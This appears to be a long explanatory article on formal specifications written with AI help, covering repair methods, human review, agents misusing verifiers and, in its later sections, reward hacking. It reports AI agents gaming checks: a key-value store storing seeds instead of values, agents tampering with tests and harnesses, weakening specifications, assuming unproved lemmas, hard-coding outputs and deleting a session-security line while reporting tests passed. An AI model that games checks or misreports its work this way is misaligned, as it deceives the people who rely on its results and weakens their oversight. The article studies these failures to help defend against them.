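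Suppose the specification accepts 2 as the answer for the list 1, 2, when the rule for ties should give 1. The record links this test to the requirement about ties, so the model repairs only the clause for that requirement. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests to try to break the specification, and repeats the process if one does.

Ye and colleagues measured how often the final specification was right on VERINA, the Lean benchmark with 189 tasks. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

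| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no repair | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Repair based on the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Repair based on tests, without separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the tests designed to break the specification | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Complete VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

The fairest comparison is with the other repair methods, which also had up to 25 rounds. Claude gained about 13 points from the separate requirements and extra tests. For the smaller model, repair without separate requirements was worse than no repair. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may need less help finding the faulty clause.

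The method can't recover a requirement that the model left off its list. The model also writes the program that supplies the expected outputs for the tests. If the model misunderstands the request, the same mistake may appear in the requirements, the tests and the specification.

If people have written the list of requirements themselves, a solver can match the generated specification against it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. A generated postcondition covers a requirement if it implies that requirement. For preconditions, the requirement must imply the generated condition. If the program must accept every n ≥ 0, a generated precondition of n ≥ 1 gets no credit, because it excludes 0. Without this rule, a model could make verification easier by excluding difficult inputs.

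Another form of tracing takes much less work and only checks whether a program's postconditions mention the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) applied it to programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote using an existing method for generating Python through Dafny. On one set of simple exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that used a definition from the specification, and 94.7 percent had no postcondition. The method's sample prompt didn't include a postcondition either.

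This check takes less than ten milliseconds, but it examines only names, so it rejects good postconditions that don't use a named definition and accepts named definitions that require almost nothing. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program has to pass this check and the examples in the problem description. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of these programs still failed hidden tests. A wrong or incomplete specification is the most obvious cause, though faulty tests could explain some of the failures.

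### Asking the user about concrete cases

If a request has two reasonable meanings, someone has to ask the user which one is right. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, does this with examples. It has a language model write several programs for the same request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is correct. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.

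Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The user agrees that 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. TiCoder then shows the user a test in which 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2, and the user rejects it. This means the result shouldn't contain repeats, so TiCoder discards the programs that produce them.

The same approach would suit formal specifications. For the request to "remove 3 from the list", a tool could ask whether [3, 5, 3] should become [5, 3] or [5], which the user can answer without knowing Lean.

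In an experiment with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent and reduced their mental effort. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark exercises, and the developers judged programs rather than specifications.

TiCoder's questions can't reveal a misunderstanding that appears in all the candidate programs. Producing enough different candidates also takes a lot of resources for larger programs. Lahiri wants future tools to rank their questions by how many bugs the answers are likely to prevent, because users will answer only a limited number of questions.

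### Team review in PDD Kit

Someone still has to approve the definitions as a whole. PDD Kit, a prototype that GitHub Next released with Microsoft Research in November 2026, bases this review on plain language. It reads the existing code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It presents the choices on decision cards and records the answers in an "intent artifact", a document that links what people meant to the formal specification in Verus.

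The team also sets a trusted boundary between the code that Verus will check and the parts the team assumes are correct, such as a third-party cryptography library. Two reviewers must approve the plan before the agent writes the code. The tool checks the proofs, runs the tests, and uses a language model to look for gaps. It sends any gaps back to the coding agent, and any contradictions in the specification back to the team for another decision.

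One of GitHub Next's example requirements is that only admin accounts get admin tokens. A natural formal version is that if a token has admin rights, its account does too. A login system that never gives anyone an admin token would satisfy that definition. Someone has to decide separately whether admins must be able to get one, and a reviewer who reads only the English may not notice that nobody has.

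GitHub Next calls it "vibe verification" when a model writes its own specification and proves statements that rule out almost nothing. PDD Kit addresses this by having people settle the intent first. But its users don't need a background in formal methods, so many of them won't be able to tell whether the Verus conditions match the English they approved. In Ho and colleagues' cryptography project, by contrast, people reviewed the main formal statements themselves. A team that reviews only the English has more reason to use the other checks.

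The only reported trial is small. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), a French summary of a Microsoft Research post, the team verified the login code of a demonstration shop named Pet Store. The work revealed existing bugs, and the developer reviewed only the intent, without reading the generated code line by line. Login rules are a good place to start because they are short and most people agree on them.

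### How well people read formal specifications

All of this review depends on people noticing when a definition is wrong, but no published study seems to directly measure how accurately they read formal specifications.

The nearest evidence comes from one of the benchmarks Silva and colleagues tested, where people had labelled specifications as strong or weak. Their figures imply that 185 of the 218 specifications were labelled strong. DafnyCert showed that 19 of those, about 10 percent, allow more than one output. Some of the 19 labels may be defensible, because the reviewers were judging whether each specification matched its task, and a task can have several right answers. The count also leaves out specifications that allow only one output but the wrong one. The programs were short, so reviewers of larger systems could easily do worse.

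Other studies measure slightly different things. The study of textbook mathematics in Lean measured how often reviewers agreed with each other, not how often they were right. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment with seven master's students who had used Dafny for six weeks. With an AI tool, they succeeded on 85.7 percent of the tasks. These tasks involved writing specifications and getting programs to verify, not finding mistakes in someone else's definitions.

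A better experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could plant known faults in specifications, give the specifications to developers with different amounts of training, and count the faults each developer finds. Until someone does this, claims that people can safely read the definitions instead of the code rest mostly on the definitions being shorter.

### Who may change the definitions

Once a team has approved a specification, it needs to know that the agent is proving the code against that version. Otherwise, an agent that can't finish a proof could weaken the requirement. Ho and colleagues require human approval for such changes, and DafnyCert enforces a similar rule automatically. Its validator regenerates the original method and specification and compares them byte by byte with the submitted file. Only the marked regions for proofs, alternative programs and test inputs may differ,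 and they can't contain unproved assumptions.

The protection has to include every definition the specification uses. If a theorem requires the list to be `Sorted` and the agent can edit `Sorted`, the agent can change the requirement without touching the theorem.

People also have good reasons to change definitions, and a short edit can have a large effect. When an edit isn't meant to relax any requirement, the team can ask for a proof that the new specification implies the old one. If the proof fails, a reviewer knows to look for a requirement that the edit removed.

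### When the code, the definitions or the intent changes

Teams can run their checks again after every change. *Formal* does this through GitHub, and rejects a change if a property is false, a proof no longer works, or the code no longer matches its Lean model. How much this catches depends on what changed and how the definitions connect to the code:

| What changed | Result of running the checks again |
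|---|---|
| The code, with a proof about the code itself | The proof fails if the code no longer meets the specification |
| The code, with tests against a separate model | The tests fail only if they include an affected input |
| The definitions, which are now weaker | The old code usually still passes |
| An outside library or service | Everything passes if nobody has updated the model of it |
| What people want | Everything passes |

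*Formal* compares the code with its model only on inputs that the specification lists. One example, a Python function that wraps an index around a ring, lists five pairs of numbers to test. The list is well chosen, since it includes 7 and −3, which would expose a Python version that simply used `%`, because Lean and Python give different remainders. But if someone later added a special rule to the function for rings with more than a thousand places, it would still match the model on all five pairs. The proofs would also still work, because they are about the Lean model. The tool's documentation warns that nothing certifies that the model is faithful.

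A team that retranslates the Rust code after each change, or verifies it directly with Verus, doesn't have this problem. But the proof still covers only what the theorem states, so if new features add behaviour that the specification doesn't mention, the old theorems can stay true while the specification describes less and less of the program.

When the code and the definitions disagree, a failed check doesn't show which one is out of date. Microsoft Research's *DeepTest* (2026) describes a tool that infers specifications from existing projects and has contributed thousands of tests to them. Using it can reveal a bug in the software or show that the inferred specification isn't what the user wanted. If an agent always updated the specification to match the code, it would turn every new bug into a requirement.

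Changes in what people want are the hardest to detect because they can happen without a change to any file. If a shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30, the old program still satisfies the old definition. Saved examples can also become outdated. The tests that a user approves in TiCoder remain as regression tests, so a test that requires the program to refuse a return on day 20 will fail when an agent makes the correct change. Someone who knows about the new policy has to change both the test and the definition.

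Lahiri lists keeping a specification current as an open problem, since most software development changes existing programs. Much of the meaning of a request such as "add caching" depends on the current code, tests and specifications. The user probably wants the same answers faster, but may or may not accept an answer that is a few minutes old. A specification written before the program had a cache can't settle that.

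## How agents misapply formal tools and specification documents

A team can have a correct, current specification and still get a bad program from an agent that isn't trying to cheat. The agent may prove facts that have nothing to do with the likely bugs, turn a clear definition into code that is far too slow, or follow a paragraph that stopped being true months ago. Researchers have measured some of these problems, but for others the best evidence is a programmer's account of one project.

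### Naming a tool without saying what to prove

In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu tested whether agents write better code when told to use a particular testing or verification technique. The agents, all Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the Zstandard compression format in Rust from its published standard. Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others added a short request such as "Use Lean 4" or "Use property-based testing". Luu also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can open while it works.

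Each of these 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at extra-high effort. A run counted as correct only if the program passed every hidden test. Nine of the prompts named formal tools, and seven of those nine did worse than the prompt with no advice:

| Prompt | Place out of 30 (30 is best) | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | 1 | Proved simple facts about indices, or restated assumptions |
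| Alloy | 2 | Modelled parts of the format that rarely had bugs |
| Lean 4 | 5 | Proved arithmetic facts unrelated to the risky code |
| Spin | 8 | Built superficial models |
| Creusot | 13 | Used it no better than Verus |
| SMT solvers | 18 | Used them as calculators |
| TLA+ | 19 | Modelled the format after writing most of the code |
| No advice | 22 | Wrote ordinary Rust tests |
| Kani | 26 | Occasionally checked the real code |
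| ACL2 | 27 | Proved facts that hardly affected correctness |

Creusot and Verus are verifiers for Rust. Kani is a model checker for Rust code, Spin is one for designs, and ACL2 is an older theorem prover. Tools like Verus and Dafny rely on automatic solvers called SMT solvers.

Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from how the prompts ranked. No prompt was far ahead of the rest, and "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, also finished slightly above the prompt with no advice. ACL2's rank is especially doubtful because Luu had to exclude the runs in which ACL2 used up the machine's 192 GiB of memory. The safest reading is that naming a formal tool brought no visible benefit.

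Luu also looked at what the agents did. One Verus proof had this form, shortened here and with names added:

```rust
proof fn offsets_ok(a: int, b: int, window: int)
    requires 0 < a <= window, 0 < b <= window,
    ensures 0 < b <= window, 0 < a <= window,
{ }
```

The proof's conclusion repeats its assumptions in a different order, so it establishes nothing about Zstandard. Other Verus proofs had real content but addressed the wrong risk. For example, agents proved that an operation stays within the bounds of an array if it starts from a valid index, but bugs rarely occurred there. They didn't use Verus on the Rust code that would run.

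The real bugs were elsewhere. Agents often forgot to reverse the order of a stream of bits, and then tested their code on data that reads the same in both directions. Another common bug was in a formula that combines two bytes into a number:

```rust
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00   // correct
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00   // wrong
```

The wrong line uses a bitwise OR instead of addition. If `byte1` is 0 and `byte2` is 1, the correct answer is 32,768, but the wrong line gives 32,512. When `byte2` is 0, the wrong line gives the correct answer. Agents with an SMT solver proved properties related to this calculation and still wrote the wrong line.

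A formal tool can also make the code worse. In one run, Alloy found a counterexample in which an 8-bit number overflowed, and the agent changed the Rust program to guard against overflow. But the program used 64-bit numbers, which couldn't overflow on any input it would receive. The change made the code more complicated without preventing a bug.

With TLA+, 159 of the 160 agents built some kind of model, but only 30 modelled entropy coding, the part of the format where bugs were common. Agents found and corrected mistakes in their models, but Luu found no case where this led to a change in the Rust code. Kani caught a serious bug in the real code in one of 160 runs.

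Agents also misused ordinary techniques such as differential testing, which ranked third from the bottom. In 135 of the 160 differential testing runs, agents did something that could count as comparing two versions, but none wrote two complete implementations. When they wrote a piece of code twice, they tended to put the same bug in both copies. Teams that use differential testing to connect Lean definitions to a program run the same risk if one agent writes both.

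The experiment's main limit is that the agents received the name of a tool but no specification. They had to decide what to prove, and they mostly chose badly, so the experiment is poor evidence about agents that implement definitions a person has written. When the ImperialViolet blogger chose what to prove about the same format, language models proved facts about its decoding tables. Those tables are part of the entropy coding, which most of Luu's TLA+ agents left out.

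The highest score in Luu's experiment also came from a prompt with more guidance, a short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes. The skill instructed agents to think of likely mistakes before writing the code, and to find inputs on which the right and wrong versions would give different results. The agents ignored some of its advice, so it isn't clear what helped. The experiment covers only one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

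### Properties that repeat the definition

Wayne noticed a similar pattern in specifications that beginners write with AI. Computer Things' *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, an issue of Wayne's newsletter from March 2026, examines a project with an AI-written Alloy model. The model has a rule about importing data, which looks like this in Lean:

```lean
def canImport (allowUnsigned signed : Bool) : Bool :=
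  allowUnsigned || signed

theorem unsigned_denied (a s : Bool)
    (ha : a = false) (hs : s = false) :
    canImport a s = false := by
  simp [canImport, ha, hs]
```

The definition of `canImport` allows an import if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data is signed. The theorem says that an import is not allowed if neither is true, which is obvious from the definition. Proving the theorem could catch a typing mistake in `canImport`, but it wouldn't reveal that another part of the program imports data without calling `canImport`. The original file didn't compile, so its author had evidently never run the check.

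The project's TLA+ model has the same weakness. One step marks an attack as detected and sets the decision to "block" at the same time. The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever an attack is marked as detected.

Wayne uses the term "obvious properties" for those that fail when someone forgets a condition or doesn't update a variable. Formal modelling is most valuable for finding subtler failures, such as those that occur when two machines act at the same moment or when a mistake causes trouble only several steps later. Wayne saw obvious properties in almost every AI-written specification, but this is an expert's impression of public projects, not a count.

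Expertise seems to make a difference. Wayne's example of a better property comes from Cheng Huang, who had AI write a specification for a storage system. The property compares each read with all the earlier writes to the same data. Huang may have been an expert, though, and the system already had a complete specification in another modelling language, so the AI had more to work from. Even with Wayne's help, a client couldn't get Claude to write a good liveness property, one that requires something to happen eventually.

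These examples give less cause for hope than Wayne's earlier writing. Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025) argued that there had never been a better time to learn formal specification, though Wayne later explained that this was an expert's perspective. The March article acknowledges that it might be "laughably obsolete by June", but Luu's agents were making much the same mistakes in September.

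### Definitions that become slow programs

When a person does supply the definitions, an agent may follow them too closely. The clearest way to define a result is often a terrible way to compute it. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it:

```lean
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | n + 2 => fib n + fib (n + 1)
```

The recursive definition of `fib`, the Fibonacci function, is easy to check against the mathematical description. But if an agent uses it as the program, computing `fib 40` takes more than 331 million function calls, because the function keeps recomputing the same smaller Fibonacci numbers. A loop that keeps the last two numbers needs about 40 additions.

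Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER to prevent such copying. They replace this function with a relation that has three rules. Two give the first two numbers, and the third allows a + b as the next number after a and b.

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection is incomplete, since an agent can easily turn the three rules back into the recursive function. The paper also reports copying in its experiments with Velvet, the verifier inside Lean. One task was to count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. The specification already contained an expression that counts them, so the agent used that expression as its program.

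For counting, the copy is good code, because the expression goes through the array once. But Gloeckle and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could write and verify programs with loops and changing variables, so they added rules against wrapping a ready-made expression in a program and had a language model check that agents obeyed. Under these rules, GPT-5's success rate on VERINA, the Lean benchmark, fell from 75.1 to 51.9 percent. The drop shows how often agents relied on ready-made expressions, but not how often they copied the specification, because some of the expressions came from Lean's library.

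A more direct measurement of speed comes from Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, a language in which people write only specifications. A specification must allow exactly one output for each input. An agent then writes a program in Dafny and proves that it meets the specification. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, implemented the same three specifications. Dafny accepted all the programs, but their running times in seconds were very different:

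| Task | Claude, first version | Claude, optimised | GPT, first version | GPT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| A billion steps of a virtual machine | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

The crash was a stack overflow, which happens when a program has too many unfinished function calls at once. The program's proof was valid but didn't cover the memory those calls need.

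GPT's work took 33 minutes and would have cost $47 at list prices, compared with 21 hours and $1,026 for Claude. Henniger and colleagues attribute much of the difference in the programs' speed to how ambitious the agents were, and they don't know whether GPT would have caught up with more time. The experiment shows that a specification can determine every output and still allow one program to be hundreds of times slower than another. It doesn't show that GPT copied the structure of the specifications.

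The optimised versions came from a separate prompt that required the agent to make the program measurably faster while keeping the proofs valid. One round of this improved every program in the table, and GPT's Sudoku solver, which had timed out before, finished in 48 seconds. For a developer who cares about speed, using a benchmark and a second prompt is probably easier than writing the running time into the theorem.

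### Proofs that take over the work

An agent that has to write a program and prove it correct can make the proof easier by making the program worse. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes an agent doing this while building a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Spiwack, who has a PhD in the field, wrote the specifications in Rocq and left nearly all the code and proofs to the agent.

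The agent sometimes changed an algorithm because a different one was easier to prove correct. It produced slow code, and once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving a revised version correct. It also altered the specification and assumed lemmas without proving them. A locked specification can prevent the last two problems, but it doesn't stop an agent from choosing a correct but slow algorithm. Spiwack therefore still had to read the generated code carefully, which is work that specifications are supposed to save.

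Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. The work usually exhausted a weekly token allowance in less than two days, and one proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines. Spiwack didn't understand the proofs well enough to tell whether the agent was lost or the proofs were badly organised, and so had no obvious way to help when progress was slow.

Writing the specification was hard too. The solver's main requirement is simple, but proving it depended on an invariant about 50 lines long. Spiwack left out parts of the invariant and, after each mistake, had to wait while the agent tried to prove something false. Spiwack thought writing the program alone by hand would have been faster, but writing both the program and the proofs by hand would have been much slower. The agent was good at adding missing lemmas in other files, repairing proofs after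 a change, and finding counterexamples to false claims.

This is one person's experience with a small project, and a larger one went better. Henniger and colleagues used Djinnlang to write a 4,088-line specification of its own translator, which turns specifications into Dafny. GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. Failed proofs revealed four bugs in the draft specification. After Henniger and colleagues corrected it, the agent completed the whole translator in a single run.

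Several things could explain the contrast with Spiwack's project, including the models used and how much Dafny automates. Djinnlang also prevents one of Spiwack's problems. Before accepting a program, it regenerates the required statements from the specification and checks that the agent hasn't changed any of them.

The prompt can also give the program's quality priority over ease of proof. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system for Lean in which the agent that writes the code doesn't write the proofs. The coding agent's instructions let it prefer a design that is easier to prove, but only if it is as correct and efficient as the alternatives. They also forbid it to make the program slower merely to simplify the proof. Someone still has to time the finished program to check whether the agent followed that rule.

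### Gaps that an agent fills silently

A document can also mislead an agent by leaving something out. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a post from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, gives a first-hand account of this. A student had written a paper about rounding numbers, with pen-and-paper proofs, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to translate it into Lean. While checking the work, the student noticed that Claude had added assumptions to some of the eight main theorems.

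The assumptions were necessary, though they could easily have looked like a way to avoid the difficult cases. When the student told Claude to remove them, Claude eventually produced a correct counterexample. The paper didn't fully define "rounding to odd", a rule that chooses the neighbouring number whose last binary digit is 1, and Claude had guessed wrong about what the rule should do in the missing cases.

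The student completed the definition, and Claude then found another counterexample. If numbers have only one binary digit of precision, that digit is 1 for every number except zero, so the rule of choosing the neighbour that ends in 1 may not determine which neighbour to choose. The theorem did need an extra assumption, but a weaker one than Claude had first added.

After about half a working day, Claude had proved four of the eight theorems as written and one more with a slight change. Two still had extra assumptions, and one had no proof. Finishing the proofs took nearly two working days in total and more than 5,000 lines of Lean. The paper had only minor mistakes, but the changes Claude made without saying so could easily have hidden them. When an agent adds an assumption without explaining it, there is good reason to ask it for a counterexample before blaming the agent or the document.

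### Outdated and conflicting passages

Coding agents rarely receive a formal specification alone. They also read design notes, comments and instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contain directions for building and testing a project. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately created conflicts between an instruction file and the existing code, agents followed the file. These conflicts were mostly over coding conventions, where the file required one style and the code used another, so the harm is visible in the finished code. An outdated command or file path could waste an agent's time without leaving any trace in the code.

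*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests a simple remedy. Users add one sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code's conventions when the documentation disagrees, and to list every disagreement in its final reply. With this sentence, both agents tested reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

A team with a formal specification would have to change the first half of that instruction, since either the code or the specification may be wrong. Asking for a report is still useful because it leaves the decision to someone who knows what the program should do.

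The evidence from larger projects is more anecdotal. *Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two cases in which outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, a game's combat specification referred to old fields for the characters' statistics. The project had already moved to a new system, but the agent followed the document and wrote code that calculated damage the old way. The code looked fine, and the mistake appeared only in testing. A script now warns the agent at the start of a session if someone has changed the code without updating the matching specification.

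An O'Reilly article argues that teams should delete most of a design document once the code exists, and keep only what the code can't express well, such as business reasons and safety limits. Otherwise the project has two specifications, and agents will often try to obey both. This is a practitioner's opinion, not backed by measurements, but it fits what happened in the game.

Henniger and colleagues encourage people to repeat themselves in formal specifications. In their example, which specifies a function that turns a number into text, one line calculates each digit as a remainder after division by 10, and a redundant line requires each character to be at most "9". If someone writes 100 instead of 10 in the first line, the two lines contradict each other for some numbers, and the verifier rejects the specification. The same contradiction could go unnoticed in an English document.

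The verifier compares only the formal statements, though. It would accept this version of the quota function, whose comment is wrong:

```lean
/-- Unused quota. Negative if the customer is over the limit. -/
def remaining (limit used : Nat) : Nat := limit - used
```

If an agent follows the comment and writes `limit - used` in Python, the code will return a negative number for a customer over the limit, as the comment describes. The Lean definition returns 0 for the same customer. Lean does not check comments, so every proof in the file still passes.

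## Code that satisfies the specification and defeats its purpose

A developer who lets an agent work until the proof goes through has given it the single goal of getting a program accepted. Usually the obvious way to do that is to write a good program, but if the specification has a gap, exploiting it may be easier.

### How the incentive works

Suppose a developer wants a sorting function and writes this specification:

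```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

The output must be in ascending order for every input, but the developer forgot to require it to have the same elements as the input. This program therefore meets the specification:

```lean
def quickest (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem quickest_sorts : Sorts quickest :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
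```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets the specification because it has no elements out of order. The proof takes one step. A real sorting algorithm also meets the specification, but its proof has to cover every comparison and recursive call.

The checker accepts both programs, so an agent rewarded for acceptance scores the same with either, and `quickest` takes far less work. If the developer also rewards speed, `quickest` scores higher, because returning nothing is faster than any real sorting algorithm.

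Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose each attempt has probability g of producing a good program that the checker accepts, and probability b of producing a useless one that it accepts. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a program, that program is useless with probability b/(b + g). With g at 2 percent and b at 1 percent, this probability is one in three. If the task is harder and g falls to 0.1 percent while b stays the same, it rises to 91 percent. If no good program can pass, g is zero and every accepted program is useless.

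Training on the checker's results can make the problem permanent. In the simplest case, training makes all accepted programs more likely by the same factor. In the first example, if training continues until every attempt passes the checker, useless programs rise from 1 percent of attempts to a third.

These numbers are only illustrations. Current models can interpret "sort" correctly, which should keep b very small for a task like this. The existence of a loophole also doesn't show that an agent will use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to sort 50 million integers as fast as possible. The test timed the program five times on the same data, so the agent could have written one that reused earlier work, but it wrote a genuine sorting program. In another task, the agent could have copied the expected results from files, but it did the work.

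Partial repairs to the sorting specification can leave a gap open. For the input 3, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3, 3:

| Requirement added to ascending order | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| Every output element is in the input | The empty list |
| The output has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Both of these | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both, and every input element is in the output | 1, 1, 3 |
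| Each element appears as often as in the input | None |

In Lean, the last requirement is `(f xs).Perm xs`, which means the output is a rearrangement of the input. Together with ascending order, it allows only one correct output for each list.

### Exploiting a gap and weakening the specification

An agent that returns the empty list exploits a gap in a fixed specification. An agent can also start with the correct specification, fail to finish the proof, and then weaken the specification. It might delete the condition that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, or add a precondition that the list is already sorted and then return the list unchanged. The checker would still accept the proof, because it is valid for the weakened specification.

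Comparing the final specification with the original reveals weakening but not exploitation, because exploitation leaves the specification unchanged.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use the term reward hacking for cases where an agent's search favours a program because the program's unwanted behaviour improves its score. For example, an agent might remove a program's locks to make it faster, and the tests might never reveal the resulting bug. By contrast, a bug that occurs when two threads run at the same time is an ordinary mistake if the tests just happen to miss it. Neither failure requires intent to deceive.

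### The database that stopped storing values

The agent that made a database six times faster is an example of exploitation. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, attributes the story to a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist. The story comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote.

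The Jitskit system uses coding agents to write a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it later. The agents revise the program over many rounds to make it faster on a given workload. In an early version, the speed did not improve for about 12 rounds, then suddenly rose about sixfold. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

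The benchmark computed each value from the key and a small seed instead of using real data, and the agent had noticed this. Its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark requested it, so the whole workload fitted in memory. The results were always right, so the program passed every correctness check.

Even the basic theorem `lookup (save s k v) k = some v`, which ignores crashes, rules out the shortcut of storing a 16-byte seed in place of the value, because the theorem covers every value v. A 16-byte seed can take 2¹²⁸ different values, while there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes, the size in Liu and colleagues' example workload. Most values therefore have no seed that reproduces them, and the proof would fail. Short retellings can make this fault sound like a database losing its data in a crash, which is harder to specify.

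Krentsel and colleagues blame the predictable test data and the requirements, which didn't explicitly demand storage of arbitrary values. The test data seems the bigger problem, because the example requirements that Liu and colleagues print already include the rule that a read must return the last value written, which is enough if the check covers all values. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on tests than on formal specifications.

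For comparison, plain Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 was given the same 18 specifications, without Jitskit's extra agents. It exploited the evaluation in at least four of them. One program truncated long values, and another postponed part of its work until the timer had stopped.

Formal verification doesn't prevent a program from being tuned to its benchmark. The blog post *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses GenDB-V, a Cornell project in which agents write database engines and formally verify them. Programs written for particular kinds of query were on average 22 to 61 times as fast as two established databases, while a general-purpose engine was 1.27 to 3.4 times as fast. According to the post, some of the code takes advantage of how the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows. The code returns correct answers on any database, but this speeds it up only on data numbered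 the same way.

The post draws on an analysis by Thomas Neumann, who has an interest in the result because he created one of the slower databases, but the arithmetic is persuasive. On Neumann's machine, moving the benchmark's data through memory takes about 280 milliseconds, and his own database answers all 22 queries in about 540. A 22-fold speed-up would cut that to about 25 milliseconds, so the faster programs can't be reading most of the data. Preparing answers in advance is legitimate if the developer knows which queries users will run, but the benchmark result is then a poor guide to the speed of other queries.

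### Agents that change the check

There is less evidence of agents weakening formal specifications. The clearest case is Spiwack's SAT solver, though Spiwack does not report how many times the agent altered the specification. It would be unfair to count the assumptions Claude added to the theorems about rounding as weakening, since some turned out to be necessary.

When a formal theorem is weaker than the written one, a reader can't tell why from the theorem alone. Lorica describes a comparison between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and the Lean version. At one point the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it proved less than the written argument. This could be an honest difficulty in translation, but a reader who relied on the Lean proof would be misled whatever the reason.

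*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, measures how Qwen-Turbo behaved while fixing bugs in real software projects. The agent tampered with the tests in 3.69 percent of runs and with the software that runs them in 8.25 percent. Those runs passed 47 and 41 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 60 percent overall, possibly because agents tamper mostly when they are already stuck. The agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.32 percent of runs, and 72 percent of those passed.

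An agent that can edit the file containing a theorem statement can weaken the statement, much as it can weaken a test. But these rates don't show how often agents would weaken theorem statements, since they are probably more familiar with changing a test to make it pass than with rewriting a Lean definition.

### Checkers as training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on many tasks and makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. A flaw in the check that grants the reward can therefore spread through everything the model writes. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to make programs for graphics processors faster. In the initial setup, 82 of 250 programs exploited a flaw in the system's timing, which made the programs appear 18 times faster overall.

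The Qwen team tried to prevent such exploitation in two ways. A language model checked whether each training task had clear instructions and tests that matched them. A separate monitor looked at how the agent reached its solution, since tests check only the final code. With both measures in place, the share of tasks solved by cheating on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If these two shares make up the total score, the total fell from about 69 to 61 percent, and a developer who looked only at passing tests would have preferred the less useful model.

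*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep revising their checks. It studies tests, scoring guides, user feedback and agents as judges, but not proof checkers. A sound proof checker would stop programs that fail on untested inputs from passing. But a more capable model would be better at finding gaps in the specification, so developers would probably still have to keep revising it.

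The team also found far more defective tasks among those Qwen never solved than among those it solved often. For these defective tasks, g may be zero, in which case only cheating can earn a reward. Removing them before training would also remove this incentive to cheat.

### SpecGuard and tasks that nobody can do honestly

In *SPECGUARD*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to prove, before an agent starts on a task, that the task is impossible because its description and tests contradict each other. They build on ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark of deliberately contradictory tasks, on which agents often edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs instead of reporting the problem. Biyani and Dvijotham report a cheating rate of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

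Obeying a wrong test can do damage. In one example, the agent was instructed to keep a line of code that gives users a new session identifier, which protects them from a known attack, but the altered test required the opposite. The agent deleted the line and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard uses three agents. In one task, the description requires years to have at least four digits, so year 1 becomes 0001, but the altered test checks for 001.

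1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that returns the intended output. Here it adds zeros until the year has four digits.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, including the demand for 001.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that the function receives the input from the test. Lean then computes 0001 and confirms that it differs from 001.

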